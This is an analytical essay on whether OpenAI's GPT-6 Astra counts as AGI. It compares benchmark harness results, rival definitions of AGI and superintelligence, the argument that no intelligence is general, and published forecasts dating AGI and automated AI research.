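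ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using them.

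Most of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is not due to reasoning effort. With that setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out, along with a misleading comparison that spread after the launch. The comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

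The headline in The Next Web exaggerates, though. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models. OpenAI had also tried the adapter's two settings on Sol, and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that they roughly tripled its results. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, so by this rough estimate most of the increase from 7.8% to 99.9% came from the new model.

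The adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with people, because it gives a model something like a person's memory of what she was thinking a minute ago. Under the Standard harness, a model has to rely on its own limited notes, so a low score may partly reflect poor note-taking. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because each gets identical conditions. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

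With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that it can learn something new quickly. But the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize accepts that they lack the open-endedness of the real world. The 99.9% run was also expensive. It cost $18,817, enough to pay ARC Prize's human testers for about 1,470 attempts at a game, before bonuses.

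Astra's other results are more mixed. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement.

| Test | What a system has to do | Astra | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline set) | complete tasks by operating ordinary computer software | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | complete technical jobs from a computer's command line | 57.9% | 55.8% |
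| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | answer expert-written questions from many academic fields | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | automate office workflows | 41.4% | 31.4% |

Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld includes credit for partly finished tasks, so it fully completed a smaller share than that. On Humanity's Last Exam it trails three models from the rival company Anthropic. The best of the three, Claude Fable 5.1, also beats Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on a composite index in the same announcement. Anyone who counts Astra as AGI because of its overall performance would therefore have trouble excluding Fable 5.1.

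Astra's weak office result is not enough to refute the claim that it is AGI, because OpenAI's tables include no human scores for comparison. An experienced office worker might score 95% on AutomationBench, or only 50%. Of the tests described here, only ARC-AGI-3 has a measured human baseline, and Astra did well on it.

The AGI Society also cautions that OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, is evidence of what the company can build but only partly of what Astra can do. OpenAI announced a proposed solution within days of the launch. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped put it into a form that software can check.

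### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). ARC Prize defines it as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. According to Fox Business, Huang and Nvidia have previously used a much easier standard, counting a system as AGI if it gets top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests across a range of fields.

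A bet that Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, provides a more concrete standard. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Marcus and Brundage agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Four are things they expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two need expert skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software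 can verify. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in hardware.

| Whose definition | Evidence on Astra | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | mixed results on computer and office tasks, no comparison with workers across the economy | not shown |
| Hassabis | a month after the launch he still put AGI at 2028 or 2029 | no |
| Marcus and Brundage | no AI had passed any of the ten tasks before Astra, as far as Marcus knew | not so far; the bet runs to the end of 2027 |
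| ARC Prize | faster than people at learning one kind of game, other skills untested | ARC Prize does not claim it |
| Nvidia | no professional exams in the launch results, though older models did well on many | probably, as earlier models may have been |

The Hassabis date comes from the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Marcus's remark comes from a post on Astra that a user copied into the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. Marcus made the remark before he could try the model.

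His bet is a poor test for the absence of AGI. A system that could do everything on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do would pass only six tasks. To reach the required eight, it would also have to pass two of the last four, which very few people could manage. This supports Forrester's objection that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for generality, but not that fewer would be evidence against it. The failures that count against Astra are those on the tasks for ordinary adults, and its ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it may be close to passing the one about video games.

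### Which disagreements are about facts

Suppose that everyone accepted the same complete set of results for Astra. Any disagreement about AGI that remained would have to be about definitions.

In his main objection, Walsh said he would eat his hat if researchers could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Testers could check that prediction in an afternoon, but the results would not settle whether such failures matter. Brockman never said that an AGI must be free of childish errors, so he could accept every failure they found and still call Astra AGI.

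The dispute with Hassabis is mostly about definitions. In April 2026 he listed abilities that AI systems still lacked, including continuous learning from experience, reliable memory and consistent reasoning. OpenAI does not claim that Astra updates its underlying knowledge as it works. Hassabis considers lasting learning essential to AGI, and people who say AGI has arrived evidently don't. The argument over harnesses is similar. Nobody doubts either score, but people disagree about whether stored reasoning is part of the system being tested or an outside aid. They disagree in the same way about the notes and context windows of earlier models.

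OpenAI's charter leaves open a question of definition and a question of fact. Someone has to decide what "most economically valuable work" covers, which Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age is a value judgement. Wages, regulation and institutions affect what counts as valuable, and the phrase gives less weight to care and ethical judgement. If it covers physical work, Astra could fail because it has no body, however well it does desk work. Even once the definition was settled, a large factual question would remain, because nobody has measured Astra against workers over a representative range of jobs.

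The missing facts could be found, but they would not produce a single verdict. Johnson concludes that Astra cannot be called AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition counts equally against the claim that Astra is not AGI.

### The case that nothing is general

Goldfeder and colleagues, among them Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, published their paper about seven months before Astra. They think the term "AGI" has a more basic problem than careless definitions. In their view, human intelligence is not general, so an AI that matched it would not be general either.

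They argue that evolution fitted humans to a small range of tasks that mattered for survival. Walking across a crowded room feels easy to us and chess feels hard, but chess is the easier of the two for computers, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, yet ordinary computers now play far better. People call him good at chess because they compare him with other people. On this view, the range of human ability looks complete to us only because we don't notice the tasks we cannot do.

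They turn this into an argument against AGI by using the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all search methods do equally well when their performance is averaged over all possible problems, with each counted equally. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for prediction methods, which is easier to illustrate.

Three boxes in a row, each full or empty, have eight possible arrangements. A learner sees inside the first two boxes and has to guess the third. Guessing that it matches the second box is right in four of the eight arrangements, and so is guessing that it doesn't. No rule can do better, because whatever the first two boxes contain, the third is full in one of the two remaining arrangements and empty in the other.

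The argument of Goldfeder and colleagues then runs roughly as follows:

1. No learning method is best for every problem. A method does well by making assumptions that fit the problems it faces, and it does worse where they fail.
2. Resources are finite. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it at those few.
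3. A system that is good at literally everything is therefore not feasible.
4. A definition of AGI that covers only some tasks, such as those people can do or those that earn money, is feasible but no longer general, so it contradicts itself.
5. Every definition of AGI is thus either infeasible or inconsistent, unless it fails for a different reason, such as being impossible to measure.

The theorem is correct, but it supports this argument much less than it seems to, because it gives equal weight to every possible problem, and almost all possible problems have no pattern. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million possible inputs, and the number of ways to label them yes or no is 2 to the power of about a million. Nearly all of those labellings look like a series of coin tosses, which nobody can learn or wants to learn.

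The problems people face have patterns, because objects persist and similar things tend to behave alike. In the example, suppose that the boxes change between full and empty at most once along the row. That excludes two arrangements, and the "matches" rule is now right in four of the remaining six, while its opposite is right in two. The "matches" rule would be wrong in both excluded arrangements, but those never occur. Similarly, the theorem is compatible with a single system that beats every person at every task people care about, provided it does worse on patternless problems that nobody sets.

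The charter limits AGI to valuable work, Hassabis to what humans can do, and the ten-ability score to the abilities of a well-educated adult. These definitions concern problems people face, so Step 3 does not apply to them. It is aimed at the definition in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which covers all computable environments. Even there the theorem doesn't apply, because the definition gives less weight to environments whose shortest description as a program is longer, so simple and regular ones dominate the score. A finite system can score well, though no finite system could get the maximum.

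Step 2 does not depend on the theorem. It assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to the others, but a system that learns arithmetic can use it in accounting, physics and cooking. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but point out that it can also hurt, an effect called negative transfer. How far tasks help or hinder each other is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. AlphaFold made its advance by concentrating on protein structures alone, whereas Astra holds leading scores in both research mathematics and unfamiliar games.

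They also allow that a broad system could match the specialists if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by routing each query to a different part of the model. This concedes most of what someone building AGI would want. A model that sends protein questions to one set of parameters and laundry questions to another is still one product that can answer both. Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do and don't mention how it is organised inside.

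The remaining charge, that the term AGI is inconsistent, depends on what "general" means. A general practitioner does not treat every illness, but the title is not a contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply. They answer that semantics matter when a word names the goal of a whole field, because believing that humans are general leads researchers to try to imitate them. That is a reasonable objection to the goal, since AlphaFold was valuable for doing something people do badly, and a programme devoted to copying human abilities might not have built it. But it does not show that AGI is incoherent.

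### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis had answered a similar public claim by LeCun in a post on X in December 2025, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that the human brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. Given enough time, memory and data, he said, a brain could learn anything computable. Elon Musk agreed with him.

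Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people always have limited time and memory, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, whatever they could do in principle.

Hassabis's distinction answers the charge of inconsistency, because a system can be general without being good in every computable environment. His appeal to Turing machines is weaker. A home computer from the 1980s could also carry out any computation if it had unlimited memory and time, and nobody would call it an AGI. A person differs from that computer in how much she can learn with the memory and years she actually has. Goldfeder and colleagues are right to insist on limits on memory and time, but the fraction of possible problems that people can handle proves little, since it is minute mainly because so many possible problems have no pattern.

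### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the term AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. The proposed measure is how quickly it acquires new skills.

SAI has two advantages over the definitions in the table. It does not use human performance as the endpoint, since that level is arbitrary for a machine. It also distinguishes being able to do a task from being able to learn it, which many arguments about AGI confuse. A system that knows no Portuguese but can learn it in an hour is more impressive, and harder to forecast, than one limited to a fixed set of languages.

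SAI does not avoid the measurement problem, however. Goldfeder and colleagues reject checklists of skills because the number of possible skills is unbounded. But to measure how fast a system learns, a tester has to choose things for it to learn, and the options are just as unbounded. The paper also restricts SAI to tasks with "utility" without defining the word. OpenAI's charter likewise leaves "economically valuable work" undefined.

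Of the existing tests, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing for SAI. It measures how much experience a system needs before it can handle something unfamiliar, and Goldfeder and colleagues consider their definition closest to François Chollet's, who created the ARC series. Astra already beats the median successful player on that measure on nearly every level. So if people adopted SAI, the argument would start again over whether small games are representative enough and which harness to use.

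The new term would also set a more demanding milestone, because exceeding people at any task they can do, after time to adapt, is more than any definition in the table requires. Someone who says AGI has arrived and someone who says SAI has not may therefore agree entirely about Astra. The paper also recommends particular research directions, including "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will change. LeCun has promoted that approach for years. Readers can accept the paper's criticism of the term AGI without accepting that this criticism supports his methods.

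### Giving up the goal, or keeping only the last stage

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that talk of AGI worsens six "traps", and they would not replace AGI with another single goal. The dispute over Astra illustrates several of these traps. In the "illusion of consensus", people who use the same word assume that they share a goal, as Brockman, Huang and Hassabis might appear to. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating AGI as a purely technical matter, which is close to Johnson's complaint about economic value. "Generality debt" builds up when researchers put off deciding what a future system is for, relying on its promised generality. The other three traps are that a vague goal encourages bad science, that goals win support for reasons other than merit, and that the pursuit of AGI excludes other disciplines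 and communities.

They propose stating specific goals and pursuing many of them. This is good advice for someone planning a research programme. "Reduce errors in hospital discharge notes" is a goal that a team can reach or miss, and the people affected can say whether they want it. The advice is less useful to forecasters, who still have to estimate what AI systems will be able to do and when, because companies are trying to build broadly capable systems whatever academics recommend. Forecasters can drop AGI as a goal and still track how broad these systems' abilities are, preferably with a profile of those abilities.

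Another response is to drop the middle stage and keep the last. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat the term AGI as too vague to be useful, but base their national security argument on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Later that year Hendrycks led the group that proposed the ten-ability score, so he apparently came to think that AGI could be made precise.

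The word "vastly" helps because if a system were far ahead of all professionals and adults, it would no longer matter whether it had reached the median professional or which adults to compare it with. But "nearly all", like "most", leaves unclear how many tasks are enough. A system that is vastly better at 80% of tasks and poor at the rest would provoke the same disputes as Astra.

An early version of that quarrel took place in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had worked out with the company's model Claude. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the community around Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, verified the proof. Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's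 Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun replied that machines still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do with about 20 hours of practice.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define superintelligence as superiority at nearly all cognitive tasks. One proof, however remarkable, does not meet that standard, so Musk's claim fails even without the argument about cars. Marcus (2026) adds in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that Alpöge guided the work over months and that Claude could not have done it alone. The term "superintelligence" can therefore be used to reject claims that fall far short of the definition. Nobody has yet had to apply it to a borderline system, and the experience with AGI suggests that it will be just as contested when someone does.

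### General capability without a general agent

All these proposals assume that the thing to define is a single system, an assumption K. Eric Drexler questioned in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described a possible future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many specialised systems each do a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing software. None of these systems needs to be general or to have long-term goals of its own.

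A collection of AI services becomes general through the services that develop new AI. Developing AI is itself a set of tasks, such as gathering data, choosing a design, training and testing, and developers can automate these one by one. Once they have automated most of them, the resulting services can build a new system whenever a customer needs something that no existing system can do. The whole collection can then cover any task that AI is able to learn, although each part of it is narrow. AI research can also accelerate in this way without any agent that rewrites itself.

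Drexler claimed that general capability does not require a general agent, though he did not claim that such an agent is impossible. He claimed that this matters for safety because people can inspect, limit and replace bounded services more easily than a single agent pursuing its own plans.

Developers got breadth from language models, which his model would not have led us to expect. A single language model now writes briefs, debugs code and plays unfamiliar games. Integration also has practical advantages. Someone organising a house move wants one assistant that knows about the lease, the van and the cat, because passing context between separate services loses information. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to build agents even if services would be safer.

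Some of Drexler's picture still holds. In OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work, one model found the proposed proof and another helped to formalise it, so the capability came from the two models together. Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend building the strongest specialists and combining them where necessary, which is close to Drexler's model.

A collection of services fits badly into the three-stage frame. By the frame's definitions, each service is narrow AI, even if it far outperforms people at its task. Together the services might do most of the world's cognitive work, yet there would be no single model to announce as AGI. They would not count under the Marcus and Brundage bet either, since its terms exclude success by ten completely separate systems.

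## Forecasts that put dates on the stages

Forecasts published in 2026 put AGI, or something close to it, anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century. Each group defines arrival differently, so they are not all predicting the same event. The groups also differ in whom they asked, when they asked, and what they told respondents to assume.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", who qualified through accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest dates for AGI. The website Metaculus combines volunteers' probabilities into a community forecast. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. It published its fourth round in September 2026, and the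 Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The AI Futures Project publishes its own authors' forecasts, most recently in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent.

| Source | What has to happen | Who answered, and when | Date with a 50% chance |
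|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | a commercial AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | experts and superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | one system passes four named tests | about 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
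| Metaculus, "first general" AI | one system passes four harder tests, one of them robotic | about 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 1,580 researchers in the whole survey, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | same survey | 2098 |
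| Lifland and colleagues | a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | the authors, November 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The Metaculus dates come from a copy of the site's list of AGI questions dated 26 July 2026.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task, and others estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants, the forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts noted at the time that the two questions had always "got very different answers". In the next round, the gap narrowed from 69 years to 56.

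The occupations date is later than the tasks date, but it should be the same or earlier, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. But both groups came from the same population of researchers, so the most likely cause of the discrepancy is the questions themselves.

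*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says the occupations date is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts' definition requires only that "machines could be built" to do the work. Respondents may still have misread the question as including deployment, which could take decades because firms replace equipment slowly and regulators may insist on human doctors and judges.

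Another possible cause is that only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the occupations question could allow for a war or an economic collapse. To explain the whole gap, though, they would have to give such an event a high probability. If they gave full automation an 85% chance by 2098 without an interruption to research, they would need to put the chance of an interruption that prevents it at about 40% to bring their forecast down to 50%.

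The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Respondents estimated dates for several specific jobs before estimating one for all occupations. Someone who has just thought about what a surgeon does will probably notice obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. "Task" may also suggest a benchmark problem, while "occupation" suggests physical work, clients and legal responsibility. According to Portfolio, the researchers do not know why the gap is so large, and say only that the definitions and the format may contribute. They could find out by giving both questions the same introduction and assumptions.

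Between 2016 and 2024, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for tasks moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Asking about occupations instead of tasks shifts the date by nearly three times as much.

The published years also depend on statistical choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each respondent's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. The judgement matters most for distant dates. If someone's highest answer is a 30% chance within 50 years, the year they would reach 50% depends on the shape of the curve the analyst picked.

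### Tests that may never take place

Metaculus avoids phrases like "every task" by naming particular tests. To count as weakly general, a system must:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for text conversation;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense by asking what pronouns refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
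- explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The "first general" system must meet harder criteria, which the prediction market Manifold reproduces in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send images and audio and try to expose the machine. It must also be able to assemble a detailed model car from instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware. The remaining tests cover academic knowledge and programming.

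Both questions require what Metaculus (2023) calls "a single unified software system", so a collection of Drexler's specialised services would not count, even if together they met every other requirement. AI Impacts asks about machines in general, so the same services could satisfy its criteria.

Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI later in July 2026 than they had in 2025. A February 2025 copy of the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* shows a community median of October 2027. By August 2025 the median had moved earlier, to April 2027, according to Metaculus, but by July 2026 it was August 2028. Forecasters pushed the date back by 16 months during a year in which models improved a great deal.

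The tests may explain this. Language models have almost certainly trained on more than ten SAT papers, the Loebner contest has not run for years, and no AI company has much reason to have a leading model play 100 hours of a game from 1984. A system could have all the abilities the question is meant to detect and still leave it unresolved because nobody had arranged the tests. Forecasters have to allow for that, so the August 2028 date is partly a prediction about whether anyone will run them.

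The median forecast for the harder question has changed little. It was July 2032 in February 2025, September 2032 in March 2026 (according to a copy stored by Longterm Wiki), and October 2032 in July 2026.

### What a conditional median means

FRI's standard is close to Level 3 (Expert) on Google DeepMind's grid, but it replaces "most cognitive tasks" with 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also compares the system with professionals' 2025 performance, so the standard stays the same if people improve with the help of AI. But a footnote in the same post describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

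FRI asked its panelists when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. This avoids Metaculus's problem because nobody has to run a test. It also adds a delay, since people may take years to agree, as the dispute over Astra suggests. Questions about what other panelists will say are also easy to misreport. FRI corrected its first report on the panel after a critic identified such an error, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the project.

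The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. FRI then asked for the year, on the assumption that this happens, and the median answer was 2050. FRI's heading for the result says that experts expect AGI before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A reader could easily take this to mean that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050, but the 50% applies only within the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century:

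0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The experts therefore give AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050. FRI also reports conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, which become overall chances of 20% and 60% when multiplied by 0.80. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so a straight line between them puts the overall median at about 2057 or 2058. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives a 40% chance by 2047.

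These results are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 99%, and the chance of AGI by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 90%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But if the person who said 80% also said 20%, and the person who said 50% also said 50%, the three products are 16%, 25% and 89%, and the true median is 25%. A different pairing gives about 50%. The true median is exactly 40% if the people most confident that AGI will arrive this century also expect it soonest. That seems the natural pattern, so 40% is a reasonable estimate for the real panel.

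### The same question put to different people

Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people would easily meet FRI's performance standard, which leaves out physical work and allows a much higher cost. AI Impacts therefore asks about the harder milestone, yet its respondents gave the earlier date, 2042 compared with 2050. Removing FRI's condition makes the gap even larger. The time the FRI panel would need to agree can account for some of the gap, but probably not for 15 years.

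Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* surveyed 421 other forecasters using AI Impacts' definition of the tasks milestone, and about half expected it by 2030. AI Impacts invited researchers at nearly 20,000 email addresses to its latest survey, and about 10% replied. According to Portfolio, the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its names from. Some of those researchers expect AI to automate their own work very soon. Researchers at these companies know the most about current systems, but they also chose to work at companies whose business depends on rapid progress, so including more of them would not necessarily make the survey more accurate.

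Another problem with the 2042 date is that the answers behind it are old. AI Impacts collected them 21 months before publication, when respondents had seen none of the models released in 2025 or 2026.

FRI's panel has made more recent forecasts, but it has been too cautious about near-term progress. In April and May 2026, it forecast how long a software task AI models would be able to complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates this length for a given success rate. The median expert expected the record at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, FRI had already said of an earlier set of forecasts that recent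 results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The panel's AGI date is not necessarily too late by the same proportion. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect AGI late if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to the work that remains. On that view, faster progress on METR's tasks is weak evidence of progress on jobs that involve unclear goals or months of accumulated context.

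*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, since a group's median can change just because different people answer. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier from the start of 2026.

### Milestones for AI research

*AI 2027* combines a story, which forks near the end, with numerical forecasts, as its co-author Eli Lifland discusses in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Its milestones are a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher, and finally artificial superintelligence, with no AGI stage in the middle. The first three measure how well AI systems can do AI research, and only the last requires breadth, so a system could reach the third milestone and still be narrow AI under the three-stage frame. *AI 2027* uses this sequence because it expects automated AI research to bring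 the remaining abilities quickly.

By the time the scenario appeared, it was faster than its authors' median forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had started the project with a median of 2027 for the intelligence explosion and had since moved it to 2028, though he still thought 2027 the most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The most likely year can fall before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for full automation of coding, for example, gave a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, but reached 90% only in 2070.

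The group has now replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This bar is lower than it might appear, because a company could prefer AI without engineers to engineers without AI and still find its engineers very useful. No company will actually face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer from other evidence that a company had reached the milestone.

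In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a simple way to date the arrival of an Automated Coder. They use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

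The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in an internal survey, while METR found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times in a study and warned that its method biased the figures downwards. With a starting value of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the uplift minus 1 has to grow from 0.04 to 19. That takes almost nine doublings and moves the date to about spring 2030.

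These forecasts have changed repeatedly. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's dates forward by about a year and a half, mainly because METR's measurements were rising faster than they had assumed. A more subjective reason was that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year.

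The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup so soon. All the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Earlier in the year the group called this last milestone "AGI", although it is much closer to Bostrom's superintelligence than to a system that matches ordinary adults.

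They support the new date with several extrapolations, most of which fall between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on data about one company, Anthropic, and some of those data are its employees' own estimates. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were only 1.3. The authors published quickly and accept that their modelling may contain errors, but doubt these would change the main conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

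### How long from AGI to superintelligence?

Some surveys have asked directly about the interval between the stages. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025). They asked about a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then about one that greatly surpasses every person in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that the second would follow within two years of the first, and a 75% chance within 30 years.

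Some respondents had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, and they may have taken superintelligence more seriously than most researchers did. Respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors gave lower figures, 5% and 50%. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of being able to do every task.

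Metaculus forecasters expect a much shorter interval. In the February 2025 copy of the site's questions, the median forecast was 42.2 months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI, and 19.7 months to a superintelligent "oracle", a system that only answers questions.

The longer interval doesn't fit well with the site's other dates. Adding 42.2 months to the October 2027 median for weak AGI puts superintelligence in April 2031, 15 months before the July 2032 date that the same copy gave for the first general AI system. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and different people may have answered each question. But the model-car requirement may also help explain the mismatch. If forecasters expect robotics to lag, they could expect a system to far surpass people at intellectual work before it meets Metaculus's criteria for "general".

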